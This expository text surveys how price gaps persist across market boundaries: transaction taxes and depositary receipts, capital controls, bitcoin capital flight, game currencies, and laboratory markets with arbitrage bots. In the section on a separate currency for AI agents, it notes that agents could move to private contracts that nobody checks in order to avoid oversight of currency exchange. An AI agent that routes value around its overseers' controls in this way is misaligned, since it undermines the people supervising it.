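Investors could avoid tax on later trades by exchanging their shares for American depositary receipts, which trade without changing the British share register. Britain therefore charged a conversion levy of 1.5 percent, three times the normal rate, on transferring shares into a depositary. The levy on a £100 share is £1.50, so a receipt can trade about that much above the share before anyone has a reason to create more receipts. The charge is worth paying for an investor who expects the receipt to change hands more than three times.

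The levy did not stop investors from trading receipts, which made up 16 percent of all trading in British shares and receipts in the second half of 1992. Investors also used futures, which were exempt. Still, the tax raised £830 million in the 1992–93 fiscal year. Campbell and Froot estimate from earlier studies that British shares changed hands less than half as often as they would have without the tax.

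### France and its depositary receipts

On August 1, 2012, France began to charge a 0.2 percent tax on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion, wherever the trade took place. Depositary receipts for these shares were exempt until December 1, when the tax began to cover them wherever they were issued, according to BOI's *Taxe sur les transactions financieres* (2012), a bulletin from the French tax authority. Until then, an investor could have avoided the tax by buying the receipt in New York instead of the share in Paris.

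Coelho found little sign that the French financial transaction tax moved trading abroad. One reason may be that doubts about the tax had already made conversion less dependable. In January 2012 brokers stopped swapping French shares for receipts because of rumors that the tax would apply abroad. BNY Mellon later told holders that it would stop creating and canceling receipts on July 31, but withdrew the plan when the government postponed the tax on receipts, according to TopForeignStocks' *French ADR Stocks to be Hit with Financial Transaction Tax (FTT)*. Had the bank gone ahead, nobody could have converted between those receipts and shares, and arbitrage between Paris and New York would have become a convergence trade.

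Investors also had easier ways to avoid the tax. They could buy a contract for difference, which pays the change in a share's price without transferring the share, or sell shares on the day they bought them, since the tax applied only to shares held overnight.

The price evidence is hard to interpret. When receipts became taxable on December 1, French shares fell sharply relative to the receipts, although the tax should have made the shares more attractive. Coelho suggests that holders canceled receipts and sold the shares in Paris, but she warns that her price estimates depend heavily on the choice of dates.

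The estimated fall in trading is smaller when measured over a longer period after the tax. Coelho found a drop of about 24 percent in the first month and cites an estimate of about 10 percent over two months. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) puts the lasting fall at 2.7 to 3.6 percent, which was not statistically significant in its main calculation. Investors had known about the tax since March and made some purchases early, which raised trading before August and exaggerated the drop that followed.

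Coelho's estimates of avoidance also changed. Her estimated elasticity of high-frequency trading (its percentage response to a 1 percent change in cost) went from about −135 in her 2014 draft to about −9 in a later version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against a financial transactions tax* (2015). The revenue shortfall is clearer. France expected €1.5 billion a year but, according to Eichfelder and colleagues, collected between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017.

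Researchers also disagree about how much these taxes harm the market. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial transaction taxes, market composition, and liquidity*, concluded that lower volume made the shares harder to trade. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2014), in *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity*, found less trading but no evidence that the shares became harder to trade. The French market regulator, AMF (2017), called the impact of existing taxes negligible.

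### Chile, Brazil and Argentina

In 1991 Chile introduced a charge on money from abroad that depended on how long the money stayed. High Chilean interest rates were attracting foreign loans, which made it harder for the central bank to control the money supply. According to NBER's *Do Controls On Capital Inflows Work?*, anyone who borrowed abroad had to leave part of the loan at the central bank without interest, at first for 90 days and later for a year. The required share reached 30 percent.

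If the interest rate is 6 percent, a borrower who brings in $100 and deposits $30 for a year loses $1.80 in interest and has $70 to use. That is a cost of about 2.6 percent of the usable money, however long the loan lasts. In general,

extra cost per year = r × u × h / ((1 − u) × k),

where r is the yearly interest rate, u is the share deposited, h is the length of the deposit in years and k is the length of the loan in years. The extra cost is 10.3 percentage points a year for a three-month loan but 0.5 points for a five-year loan.

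Borrowing shifted toward longer loans under Chile's rule, and *Controls on Capital Inflows* (De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdes, 2000) found this to be the most lasting effect. The gap between Chilean and foreign interest rates widened after the rule began, but the study found no significant long-run effect on the gap or on the real exchange rate. *The Chilean-Style of Capital Controls* is more favorable, concluding that the rule gave the central bank more freedom and reduced inflows despite evasion. Both studies found a shift to longer loans, so the evidence for that shift is firmer than the evidence for a lasting price gap.

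In October 2009 Brazil went further and put a 2 percent tax on foreign money entering its share and bond markets. Foreigners could still invest in Brazilian companies through American depositary receipts without bringing money into the country, so in November the government added a 1.5 percent tax on depositing shares to create new receipts. As with the British charge, a receipt could then trade about 1.5 percent above the local share before it became profitable to create more receipts.

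A control on money coming into a country should make shares cheaper at home than abroad, and a control on money going out should make them more expensive at home. Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen (2009), in *International Financial Integration through the Law of One Price*, found both effects in shares that trade in both places. The price gaps also varied with how strict the controls were.

Outflow controls raise prices in the home market even when conversion still works, as happened in Argentina. In December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals and transfers abroad. Depositors could still use their deposits to buy Argentine shares, convert them into receipts and sell those in New York for dollars. At the official rate of one peso per dollar, a depositor who paid 100 pesos for shares and sold the receipts for $80 gave up a fifth of the money to get the rest out. An arbitrageur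 could do the reverse, buying the receipts for $80 and selling the shares for 100 pesos, but the pesos would then be stuck in Argentina. The gap measured what people would pay to move money, as the Korean bitcoin premium did.

### Bitcoin and China's capital controls

Chinese residents could similarly use Bitcoin to get around the authorities' limit of $50,000 of foreign currency per person per year. They could buy coins with yuan on a Chinese exchange, send them to a foreign exchange and sell them for dollars. Hu, Lee and Putniņš (2020), in *Capital Flight*, used known exchange addresses on the blockchain to find users who were net buyers in China and net sellers abroad on the same day. They estimate that these users moved about $4.6 billion between September 2011 and February 2018, or 28 percent of net trading on the Chinese exchanges they could identify.

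These users avoided the controls by buying bitcoin in China and selling it abroad, and they did this more when bitcoin was more expensive in China. Each extra percentage point in the Chinese premium was associated with about $78,000 more of this trading a day. An arbitrageur would have traded in the opposite direction, so these trades pushed the two prices further apart.

*Slowed-Down Capital* (Chen and Sarkar, 2022) covers June 2014 to December 2016 and measures the pressure on China's capital controls partly by the gap between the yuan's exchange rates inside and outside the country. When the pressure rose, bitcoin became more expensive on Chinese exchanges and cheaper on foreign exchanges with lax identity checks. Exchanges registered in the United States mostly showed no such effect. Growing Chinese enthusiasm for bitcoin could explain the higher price in China, but not the lower price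 on the foreign exchanges best suited to anonymous selling.

The $4.6 billion figure could be too low or too high. The known addresses covered only about 12 percent of the trading volume that exchanges reported, and counting residents who sold through a partner abroad adds about $1.5 billion. But Chen and Sarkar argue that a later version of the study probably overstates the flows because it treats trades made at a loss as capital flight. Speculators and criminals also lose money on trades, and the method also flagged about half of the supposed capital flight as illicit.

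Bitcoin was a minor route for moving money out of China. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that $201 billion left the country through false trade invoices in 2014 alone. China could not block transfers on the blockchain, but it could close the exchanges where residents bought bitcoin with yuan. The flows through bitcoin almost stopped after March 2017, partly because people expected the authorities to close them.

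### A separate currency for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for AI agents, which would provide "partial insulation" between the agents' rapid transactions and the rest of the economy. Owners might exchange it for ordinary money, for example to give an agent a computing budget, with people overseeing the exchange to some degree. The degree of insulation depends on how the overseers control the exchange. If they charge a fee and approve everyone who pays, the fee acts as a tax, and agents' demand can still raise outside prices. If they approve only a fixed amount, they impose a limit. Even without an official limit, human reviewers can check only so many requests a day, so review could itself limit the exchange when demand surges.

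A cap on exchanging money also works differently from one on goods. Traders who sell credits in the sandbox receive the agents' currency and need dollars to buy more credits outside. Suppose one unit of the currency is worth $1, traders exchange everything they take in, and the overseers approve $96,000 a day. That covers the proceeds from selling 10,000 credits at $9.60. If the sandbox's no-trade price then rises from $10 to $11, the same $96,000 covers only about 9,000 credits. The sandbox price rises to $10.64 and the outside price falls from $8.10 to $8.09. The cap protects people outside, but agents get fewer credits just when they want more. It also wouldn't stop losses from spreading through a firm that trades in both markets, as happened in the crises of 1998 and 2007.

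Goods that can leave the sandbox would weaken the supervision. If an agent could buy credits inside for $9.60, transfer them out and sell them for $8.10, it would lose about a fifth of its money after the $0.50 cost of crossing, roughly what the depositor in the Argentine example gave up. An owner in a hurry to get dollars out might accept that loss. The overseers would therefore have to watch every transferable good as well as the currency, or block transfers out of the sandbox.

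Agents could also do what Swedish bond investors did and switch to contracts outside the rules, such as private agreements that follow a sandbox price but pay in dollars. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people will often be unable to oversee agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Checking only currency exchanges makes oversight manageable, but it also gives agents a reason to use contracts that nobody checks. A platform worried mainly about money that enters and leaves within seconds could instead require a deposit for a fixed period, which needs no human approval. Chile's experience suggests that a deposit requirement would make money stay longer more reliably than it would keep prices apart.

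A platform that taxed or limited crossing on its own could lose its business to platforms with free exchange, as Stockholm lost trading to London. Britain kept collecting its tax because a buyer of British shares had to be on the British register, whichever broker handled the trade. A platform has similar power only over things agents cannot get elsewhere, such as time on its own computers.

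## Game currencies, platform credits and AI agents' money

An operator that closes a sandbox platform's official currency exchange still has to decide what agents may transfer to one another. Online game operators have faced the same choice for more than two decades. They issue money that can be spent only inside the game, but players have still moved value in and out, sometimes through an official exchange and sometimes against the rules.

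Money and goods can cross a boundary separately, but a trader who brings compute credits into the sandbox needs both to cross. The table compares how money and goods cross the boundaries of three large walled economies.

| Economy | Money going in | Money coming out | Goods that sell for outside cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Life | Official exchange | Official exchange, for a fee | Few, since most items work only there |
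| World of Warcraft | Official token | Only as game time or store balance | Gold, against the rules |
| Steam | Card or similar payment | None | Weapon skins, on outside sites |

### Linden dollars: money in both directions

Second Life is a virtual world that Linden Lab opened in 2003. Residents pay one another in Linden dollars for clothes, houses and services, and trade Linden dollars for US dollars on the company's exchange, the LindeX. *Second Life Billing Policies* describes how the company matches one resident's sale with another's purchase and pays the seller what remains after fees. Unlike a stablecoin issuer, Linden Lab doesn't promise a price. Sellers get a US dollar credit that they can spend on subscriptions and land fees or send to an outside account, according to *Buying and selling Linden dollar*. The company reported in *Updates to LindeX and Credit Processing Fees* that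 residents withdrew $60 million in one year.

The fees are high by the standards of financial markets. On June 15, 2026, the buying fee rose from 10 to 11 percent, its minimum fell from $1.49 to $0.49, and its maximum rose from $14.99 to $29.99, according to Modemworld's *LL Announces Second Life Fee Changes* (2026), a post on a Second Life blog. The selling fee has been 5 percent since March 2023 (Modemworld's *LL announce fee changes for Second Life land and Lindex* (2023)), and the 2026 changes did not include it. The table gives the cost of buying Linden dollars and selling them again, excluding any charge for sending the money to a bank.

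| Amount | Cost of buying and selling before June 15, 2026 | Cost afterward |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| $100 | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| $1,000 | 6.5% | 8.0% |

Linden Lab does fix the rate for one purpose, land fees, which some landholders have been able to pay at L$250 to the dollar since 2023. If the LindeX price fell to L$300 to the dollar, a landholder who owed $100 could buy the L$25,000 for about $92.50, including the exchange fee. These landholders therefore have a reason to buy once the rate passes about L$278 to the dollar, which supports the price up to the amount of their land bills.

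Most items sold in Second Life, such as an avatar's coat, have no outside price to compare because they are useless elsewhere. Their prices are probably tied to outside markets through the people who make them. A designer who can earn $10 for a piece of work elsewhere has to charge about L$2,630 in Second Life to keep $10 after the selling fee. A customer who buys Linden dollars for that purchase pays about $11.70.

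### When Linden Lab banned other exchanges

Until 2013, independent websites also traded Linden dollars. In May of that year, Linden Lab changed its terms to ban trading anywhere except the LindeX, citing protection against fraud (Modemworld, 2013). It may also have had other motives, since the US Treasury had issued guidance on virtual currencies two months earlier, and Modemworld put the commissions passing through one rival, VirWoX, at about $500,000.

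The ban mostly worked. About eight exchanges suspended trading within days, and Hypergrid Business, a news site about virtual worlds, soon counted at least 16 closures and three exchanges still open. After an outcry, Linden Lab let outside firms resell Linden dollars but not buy them back. Hypergrid Business reported that these resellers attracted foreign customers by offering local payment methods. Linden Lab later ended the program, and from August 1, 2015, the LindeX was the only authorized seller (Modemworld's *Second Life L$ Authorised Reseller programme to close* (2015)).

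The banned exchanges were easy to target because they had names, websites and cash machines inside the virtual world. Their customers could also still get dollars through a lawful substitute. With no authorized competitor left, Linden Lab could later raise the cost of converting currency without losing that business to a cheaper exchange.

### The World of Warcraft token: money in, no money out

World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game in which players earn gold by completing quests. Its operator, Blizzard, did not sell gold for money before 2015, but players bought it on the grey market for about $20 per 15,000 to 20,000 gold, according to *Understanding Currencies in Video Games* (2022).

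In 2015 Blizzard introduced the WoW Token. A player buys one for money ($20 in the United States) and sells it for gold on the game's auction house. The player who buys it with gold can redeem it for 30 days of game time or, in the Americas since February 2017, for $15 of Blizzard store balance. Players cannot trade tokens in any other way or move them between characters or accounts, according to Blizzard's *Trade a WoW® Token for Battle.net Balance*. The store balance cannot be refunded or transferred, according to PC Gamer's *WoW Tokens can now be converted into Battle.net Balance*.

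Suppose a token sells for 200,000 gold. The player who spends money pays 10 cents per 1,000 gold, and the player who spends gold gets 7.5 cents of balance per 1,000. An unauthorized seller can hardly charge more than 10 cents, because buyers can get gold officially at that price without risking their accounts. When the official exchange opened in the Americas, a token sold for 30,000 gold, which works out to 67 cents per 1,000, while the grey-market price above implies $1.00 to $1.33.

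The token also sets a lower limit on the price of unauthorized gold, but a weaker one. If the price fell to 5 cents per 1,000, a player who wanted game time could buy 200,000 gold for $10 and swap it for a $15 balance. But that balance is useful only to people who want to spend it with Blizzard, so this demand can run out. A player who wants cash for gold still has to break the rules to sell it.

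### Steam: one skin, two prices

Steam is an online computer game store run by Valve. Customers can keep money in a Steam Wallet, and players of Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike 2 use it to buy and sell skins, which change only how a weapon looks. Under Valve's *Steam Subscriber Agreement*, wallet funds "have no cash value and are not exchangeable for cash", and a customer's balance plus a day's spending cannot exceed $2,000.

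A player can sell a skin for dollars or yuan on an outside site, then transfer it through Steam as if it were a gift. *CSTrader* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the estimated value of all tradable skins at $4 billion to $5 billion in late 2025. Steam takes about 15 percent of each sale, while NetEase BUFF, the main Chinese site, takes 1 to 3 percent and lets sellers withdraw yuan. Players cannot transfer a newly acquired skin for seven days.

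The same skin therefore has a wallet price and a lower cash price. Skinbase's *CS2 Marketplace Price Spread Report* (2026) compared 8,661 items on June 20, 2026, and found that Steam was more expensive for 98.8 percent of them, with a median Steam price 55 percent above the lowest outside price. Skinbase sells price-comparison services, and its method exaggerates the gap somewhat because it takes the cheapest of at least four outside sites. It also uses asking prices, which may differ from what people pay. But the figure is close to the one in SellYourSkins' *Why is the value of my skins lower than on Steam?*, which puts the cash value of popular skins at 60 to 70 percent of the Steam price. SellYourSkins buys skins, so it has a reason to quote low.

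At the median gap, a skin that costs $100 on Steam costs about $64.50 outside. The table shows the implied value of a wallet dollar, with fees of 15 percent on Steam and 2 percent outside.

| Aim | Steps | Cash per wallet dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Add wallet money by card | Pay $100, receive $100 | $1.00 |
| Add wallet money through a skin | Buy outside for $64.50, sell on Steam for $100, keep $85 | $0.76 |
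| Turn wallet money into cash | Buy on Steam for $100, sell outside for $64.50, keep $63.21 | $0.63 |

Fees alone would explain a Steam premium of about 15 percent. Most of the rest arises because wallet money buys fewer things than cash. A player who wants a $60 game could get it for about $45.50 by buying a skin for cash outside Steam, selling it on Steam and spending the wallet money on the game. Such sales narrow the gap, but the seven-day wait, the risk of fraud and the daily limit restrict them.

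### Rule changes on Steam

Valve has tried several times to restrict the use of skins and other items outside Steam. It sent cease-and-desist letters to gambling sites that accepted skins as chips, according to Rhizome's *Skins, Chips, and Stone of Jordans*. In October 2019 it stopped players from transferring newly bought keys, which open cases of random skins, because fraud networks were using them to turn stolen money into cash. Players could still transfer skins, so the cash trade continued.

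In October 2025 a change to the game itself had a larger effect on prices. Players could already exchange ten skins of one rarity for one of the next, and Valve now let them exchange five of the rare "Covert" skins for a knife or a pair of gloves. Knives and gloves had previously come mainly from cases, at odds of about 0.26 percent. If Covert skins cost $50 each and a knife cost $500, a player could convert $250 of skins into a $500 knife. Covert skins rose in price as players bought them to convert, and knives and gloves fell in price as the supply grew.

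The Young Reporter's *First-person shooter game leaves young Chinese players with heavy losses* (2025) dates the collapse to October 22 and puts the loss at almost $2 billion. Shi and colleagues date it to October 25 and say earlier rule changes moved the market's estimated value by hundreds of millions of dollars. These totals multiply the latest prices by the number of items, so nobody withdrew $2 billion. An index of skin prices was 15.6 percent lower on November 15 than on September 25. The loss still affected people who had paid cash for skins, even though wallet balances couldn't be moved out of Steam.

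Shi and colleagues also simulated AI agents that traded skins during this period, using Steam prices and a 2 percent selling fee typical of outside sites. A real trader could not have combined the two, so the simulated returns would translate into cash only if outside prices moved in proportion to Steam's.

### Whether closing the official window is enough

Operators commonly deny that their currencies are money. Second Life Wiki's *Linden Dollar* describes Linden dollars as "not a currency", and Valve's wording is similar. This wording may matter to a regulator, but it doesn't stop people from paying for the currencies or for goods bought with them.

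Players kept trading gold for real money despite a ban on official exchange, including in Lineage, a South Korean role-playing game. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) estimated that Lineage players traded game money for about $60 million a year. The estimate counts only about 40 percent of the volume listed on trading websites, because listings overstate completed trades. Buyers pay on another site or by bank transfer, so the game's operator sees only one account giving gold to another.

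Sellers can also respond to outside prices by producing more game money. They often use large farms of bots, according to *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022). If a bot earns 100,000 gold a day and costs $2 a day to run, its owner breaks even at 2 cents per 1,000 gold. A higher gold price brings in more bots, and a rise in electricity prices raises the break-even price. The cost of running bots thus influences the price of gold, and the same would apply to a sandbox currency that agents earn by working.

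These records show that a ban does not stop value from moving between a game and outside markets. They are weaker evidence of how closely prices track each other under a ban, because a ban widens the price gap that can persist. If a buyer of unauthorized gold has a 10 percent chance of losing it to the operator's enforcement, the gold has to cost at least 10 percent less than official gold. The contrast with Second Life suggests that a ban works better when the operator offers a lawful alternative and when the trade depends on a few visible firms.

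### How a good carries the link

Suppose a sandbox platform pays agents in tokens that they can never exchange for dollars. A token still has a dollar value if an agent can spend it on something that sells outside:

dollar value of a token = (1 − selling fee) × outside price / price in tokens.

An agent that wants to turn platform credit into dollars buys the good that resells for the most per dollar of credit. On Steam, a typical skin returned 63 cents per wallet dollar. Valve also lets customers spend wallet funds on hardware, and a $500 device that resold for $400 would return 80 cents. Sellers still accept the lower return on skins, probably because purchase limits or the trouble of reselling devices restrict how much they can cash out through hardware.

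If several goods can move between an agent economy and the outside market, traders can profit without exchanging tokens for dollars. Suppose a compute credit costs $8 outside and 10 tokens inside, and a unit of data storage costs $4 outside and 5 tokens inside. At either good's prices, a token is worth 80 cents. Then agents want more computing, and the credit rises to 12 tokens. A trader can buy five credits outside for $40, sell them inside for 60 tokens, use the tokens to buy 12 units of storage, and sell those outside for $48. Such trades raise the outside price of computing and lower that of storage, so the agents' change in demand affects people outside even though no tokens leave.

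If the platform instead issues twice as many tokens and every token price doubles, the same five credits bring in 100 tokens, which buy ten units of storage worth $40. The token is now worth 40 cents instead of 80, but there is no profit and outside prices do not change. A closed currency can therefore keep general inflation in the sandbox from affecting outside prices, but shifts in what agents want can still affect them. In the same way, swaps between bitcoin and ether kept their premiums in South Korea nearly equal.

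If a platform issues no currency, its agents might choose one themselves. Players of Team Fortress 2, another of Valve's games, could trade only by barter. Baumer and Kephart (2015), in *Prices and Real Activity in Team Fortress 2*, found that a small set of goods came to serve as money, and that prices commonly quoted in one of those goods tended to move with its exchange rate.

Services can also link an agent currency to outside prices. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same vacation accommodation, where one gives way and the other pays it in agent currency. If the user who gets the room would have paid $30 for the other side to give way, and the assistant pays 60 units, each unit has an implied value of 50 cents to that user. This works even if the currency can't be exchanged directly for dollars, as long as agents can use it to buy something that people outside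 also value.

### Stablecoins and agent payment protocols

A payment protocol is a set of rules for how an agent requests, authorizes and completes a payment. For arbitrage, the protocol matters less than the kind of money it moves.

The exchange Coinbase introduced the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. A server answers an agent's request with a price, using the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, and the server checks it and delivers the data or service. The recipient then owns ordinary USDC, which it can send to any address or sell on an exchange, although the issuer, Circle, can freeze tokens at an address. An economy that runs on these payments has no currency boundary, because its money already has an outside price.

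Card payments make a weaker link between agent economies and outside markets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records to prove what a user authorized, and works with cards and bank transfers as well as stablecoins. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a protocol that month for purchases through ChatGPT. An agent with a card can buy from a shop but receives nothing that it can hold, lend or pay to another agent. It can still choose the cheaper of two sellers, which narrows price gaps for the things its user needs.

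Money that moves freely between markets does not tie together the prices of goods that can't move between them. If a sandbox's compute credits work only there, paying for them in USDC doesn't let anyone bring in cheaper credits from outside, although agents whose tasks can run in either place would buy compute outside if it were cheaper there.

### Compute time and model credits

Many firms rent out graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, by the hour, so an hour of use has a public price in outside markets. Because a trader cannot store an unused hour until the price recovers, arbitrage has to happen across places or through contracts for future hours.

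Some operators allow resale. Amazon Web Services lets customers sell the remainder of certain long-term server commitments on its own marketplace. As of 2025, it charged 12 percent of the upfront price and required sellers to have a US bank account. At that rate, the fee on a credit worth $8 would be $0.96, almost twice the $0.50 wedge in the running example. The San Francisco Compute Company runs a market where customers can sell processor time they bought but don't need.

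Prepaid credits for AI models are much more closed. As of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both sold nonrefundable credits that expired after a year, and OpenAI also barred customers from transferring them. The nearest game equivalent is the Steam Wallet. The AI company's published price sets a ceiling on the price of credits traded between agents, because no agent able to buy directly would pay another agent more. There is no comparable floor, because an agent with too many credits cannot sell them back to the company.

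Customers can sell a model's output outside the platform, however. OpenAI lets them build applications on its models and charge their own users. An agent with $100 of spare credits can therefore use them to translate documents for an outside client and collect dollars. This takes work and a willing customer, so it ties the price of credits to outside prices more loosely than trading skins does. But prohibiting it would defeat the purpose of most model credits. There is also a grey market in stolen access. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models and sell access to others.

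### Data, software, event contracts and tokenized shares

Data and software cost almost nothing to copy, so a buyer allowed to resell them competes directly with the original seller. Licenses therefore usually forbid resale. Exceptions include a 2012 ruling by the European Union's top court that owners of a permanent license for downloaded software can resell it. Subscriptions and paid access to a database give the buyer nothing permanent to resell. When one seller supplies both agents and people, it decides whether they pay the same price, as retailers do when they sell in many countries.

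Prediction-market contracts are easy to compare because they have a fixed payoff. On Polymarket, positions are blockchain tokens that a holder can send to another address. On Kalshi, contracts ordinarily stay in the customer's account, so a trader has to sell on the exchange or wait for the event. Either way, the contract links only the prices that agents and people would pay for a claim on one event, and has no direct effect on the price of computing or data.

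Tokenized shares vary more in how freely holders can move and redeem them. The company Backed launched its xStocks in June 2025, with a share held in custody for each token. Holders can move the tokens between blockchain addresses, but Backed does not offer them to Americans, and only customers who pass its checks can create or redeem them. Robinhood's European stock tokens, launched the same month, were contracts that customers could not move out of its app. Tokens in BlackRock's money fund can move only between approved holders, and the minimum investment is $5 million. Share tokens also trade when stock exchanges are closed, so arbitrage is harder on weekends, as it was for USDC in March 2023.

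### How the candidates rank

The table ranks the candidates by how closely each would tie an item's inside price to its outside price. The ranking is a judgment based on their transfer and redemption terms, which set most of the gap between the two prices, not on measured gaps.

| Rank | Candidate | Transfer and resale | Redemption | Outside price | Likely tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stablecoin balances | Any holder, unless the issuer freezes the tokens | Approved customers, about $1 less fees | Continuous | Very tight in normal times |
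| 2 | Transferable share tokens | Eligible holders | Approved customers, for the share or its value | Stock exchange, in trading hours | Tight on weekdays |
| 3 | Prediction-market contracts | By token on Polymarket, by sale on Kalshi | $1 if the event happens, $0 if not | Other platforms | Tight within a platform, looser between platforms |
| 4 | Compute time | Only on some marketplaces, with fees up to 12% | By using it before it expires | Hourly rental rates | Moderate |
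| 5 | Model-access credits | Not permitted by OpenAI | By using them, usually within a year | Published price list | Ceiling only, plus what the outputs earn |
| 6 | Data and software licenses | Usually forbidden | None | Often private or set by the seller | Weak |

The stablecoin ranks first only for the money itself. The fourth row matters more for the price of computing, because agents would be using up compute time that people outside also want. Compute prices could stay close even if a platform paid agents in a currency that never left it, provided it let them resell compute time outside. The agents' money would then trade at a discount, as a Steam balance does, and the discount would depend on the cheapest way to turn it into outside money.

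Operators can also change any of these terms at short notice. Linden Lab's ban took effect the day residents had to accept the new terms, and Valve's 2025 update moved prices within days. A trader who holds model credits or platform tokens has to allow for that risk, which widens the wedge even while the rules permit the trade.

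## Laboratory and simulated markets with human and AI traders

Market records seldom show what two goods were really worth or everyone who could have traded on the price gap between them. In an experiment, the researcher sets the goods' values and chooses who can trade, and can change one rule while holding the others fixed.

### Twin shares in the laboratory

In *A Test of the Modigliani-Miller Invariance Theorem and Arbitrage*, Charness and Neugebauer (2018) had groups of about nine students trade two related shares for ten short periods. At the end of each period, the first share paid a random dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, and the second paid 24 cents more on average. Both shares were worthless after the tenth dividend. The second share should therefore have cost 240 cents more than the first at the start, and this difference should have fallen by 24 cents after each period. Students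 could borrow and sell short up to a limit, without fees or margin calls.

In the riskless version, the second share always paid 24 cents more than the first. In the risky version, the computer drew the two dividends independently. Suppose the first share trades at 240 cents in the first period and the second at 500. A student who buys the first and sells the second short collects 260 cents. In the riskless version, the student pays out 240 cents more in dividends than they receive and keeps 20 cents for certain. In the risky version, the expected profit is also 20 cents, but its standard deviation is about 104 cents, so the trade loses money roughly two times in five.

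| | Riskless version | Risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, with opposite gaps canceling | 3.7% | 22.5% |
| Average size of gap | 16.4% | 29.1% |
| Average size in a group's first market | 22.9% | 39.8% |
| Average size in its fourth market | 15.1% | 20.4% |
| Orders that created a chance for arbitrage | 5.5% | 10.2% |

The first row supports the law of one price when arbitrage is riskless, since the average gap of 3.7 percent is not significantly different from zero. But gaps in both directions remained, and their average size regardless of direction was 16 percent, even though closing them was free and certain to make a profit. The evidence that risk affects the size of the gaps is weaker than the evidence that it affects their average, because there were only 12 riskless groups and eight risky ones, and by the fourth market the difference in size could have been due to chance.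 In the risky version the second share was consistently too expensive, which Charness and Neugebauer could not fully explain.

When an arbitrage opportunity arose in these markets, a student bought the cheaper share and sold the more expensive one together only about 1 percent of the time. In the other cases, separate trades removed the opportunity, usually starting with the share that offered the better bargain. The median response took four seconds. Buyers and sellers who can reach both markets can evidently narrow a price gap by choosing the better price, without specialist traders.

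Other experiments had mixed results. In the 1992 Iowa presidential market, where people bet real money on the election, anyone could exchange a full set of contracts at the issue price. Charness and Neugebauer report that price gaps were common but traders closed them quickly. In Abbink and Rockenbach (2006), students and professional traders worked individually on a task with cash, options, bonds and stock. Both groups still missed arbitrage profits after hours of practice.

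### One arbitrage bot among nine people

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, repeated the riskless version with students in Newcastle and added one of three trading bots to some of the groups. The fast bot bought the cheap share and sold the expensive one as soon as the quoted prices allowed a guaranteed profit. The slow bot did the same, but only if the opportunity was still there after people had taken four more actions. The third bot also posted its own offers. The table compares each bot's earnings per market with the expected value of one student's starting portfolio.

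| Bot | Average size of gap | Arbitrage trades per period | Earnings relative to one student's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | | |
| Slow | 18.2% | 1.0 | 8% |
| Fast | 18.4% | 3.1 | 24% |
| Posting offers | 9.5% | 4.9 | 29% |

The fast bot traded three times as often as the slow one and earned three times as much, but the price gap was the same with both. This suggests that people closed many of the gaps when the bot was slow, and that the fast bot earned much of its extra profit by reaching those gaps first.

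The third bot linked the two markets more closely because it did not wait for a gap to appear. If a student bid 200 cents for the first share with ten dividends to come, the bot could bid up to 440 cents for the second, minus a random profit margin. If someone accepted a bid of 410, the bot would sell the first share to the original bidder for 200, receive 240 cents more in dividends than it paid out, and keep 30 cents. This connected students selling the second share with students buying the first. The bot also brought prices closer to the expected dividends, a result Angerer and colleagues had not predicted.

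All of the bots' profits came from the students. The third bot's earnings equaled about 3 percent of each student's starting portfolio. Students who did badly on a short reasoning test did not lose more to the bots than other students did.

The size of the gaps is hard to generalize to other markets, because without a bot, the Newcastle students left gaps twice as large as students in California did in almost the same game. Comparisons within the Newcastle experiment are more reliable, and they show that one arbitrageur can narrow a gap considerably. They do not test the prediction that a lone trader limits how much it trades, because the bots followed fixed rules instead of choosing the most profitable quantity. Angerer and colleagues did not study competing bots either, but they cite a 2018 experiment by Bossaerts and colleagues in which more competition and richer traders reduced arbitrage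 opportunities, while looser limits on borrowing and short selling did not.

### Agents that learned to carry fruit

These bots had arbitrage written into their rules. In a DeepMind study, *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues examined whether agents would discover arbitrage on their own. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulated world of apple and banana trees. Some were good at growing apples but preferred to eat bananas, and the others were the reverse. They could offer up to three pieces of one fruit for up to three of the other.

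One region had mostly apple trees and another mostly banana trees, with a mixed region between them. On a map without walls, an apple cost one banana everywhere. Thick walls stopped both movement and trade between regions, and an apple cost a third of a banana in the apple region and three bananas in the banana region. These were the lowest and highest prices the rules allowed, so the gap may have been larger without those limits. Thin walls stopped agents from walking between regions but let them trade across the border. Most trades took place at the borders, where an apple cost about two-thirds of a banana on the apple side and one and a half bananas on the banana side.

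Trade across the thin walls narrowed a ninefold gap to a little over twofold, although no agent bought fruit to resell it. Agents in the middle region grew their own fruit and sold it across the border where the price was higher.

Reselling appeared only when Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees in the middle region to a quarter or a tenth of normal. At a quarter, half of the agents there learned to buy fruit on one side and sell it on the other. These resellers got about half of their trading stock this way, and earned 22 percent more than the other apple growers or 32 percent more than the other banana growers. At half the normal number of trees or more, no agents there learned to resell.

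The price gap was wide while these merchants were trading. An apple grower who had become a merchant could sell two apples for three bananas on one side, then trade the bananas for nine apples on the other. Johanson and colleagues did not test whether the merchants narrowed the gap, so their results show that agents can discover arbitrage but not how much it brings prices closer together.

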